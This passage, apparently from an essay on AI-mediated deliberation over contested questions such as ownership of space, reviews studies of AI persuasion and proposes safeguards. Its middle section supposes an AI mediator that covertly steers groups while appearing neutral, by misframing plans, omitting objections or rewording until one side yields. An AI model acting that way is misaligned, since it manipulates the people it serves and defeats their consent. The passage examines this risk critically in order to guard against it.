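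The human mediators were other participants, not trained professionals, so the AI might do less well against an expert. The AI also didn't check facts, so it could lead people to agree on a false belief, which would be no improvement. A question about public policy in Britain is also much easier than one about the permanent ownership of space.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a model on the result. But staff had to remove duplicates, combine similar statements and turn them into principles suitable for training. Each of these steps gave the company some influence over what the public appeared to have said.

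An AI mediator could steer people in the same way while appearing neutral. In the example of the 100 regions, it might describe the Settlers' plan as a compromise, leave out the strongest objection, or keep rewording a proposal until the Pilgrims gave in. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 language models on almost 77,000 people. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. An organiser who wanted a particular result could use the same methods in a mediator.

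AI can help people discuss politics without changing their minds. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle and colleagues (2023) gave people an AI assistant that suggested more considerate wording during online arguments about gun control. The conversations improved, but the participants' views on policy did not systematically shift. A tool like this, which helps people understand each other, is safer than one trained to produce agreement.

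Bostrom and colleagues consider a "super-persuader" that could talk almost anyone into almost anything. Consent would no longer show that a deal was fair. They suggest consent might count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser. Advisers would help if the three groups could choose them from different developers, but much less if every adviser were a copy of the mediator. Organisers could also publish each draft, let dissenters attach their own statement, and have a second group repeat the process with a different AI system. If the two groups reached very different agreements, the choice of mediator might have affected the result, and nobody should make either agreement permanent.
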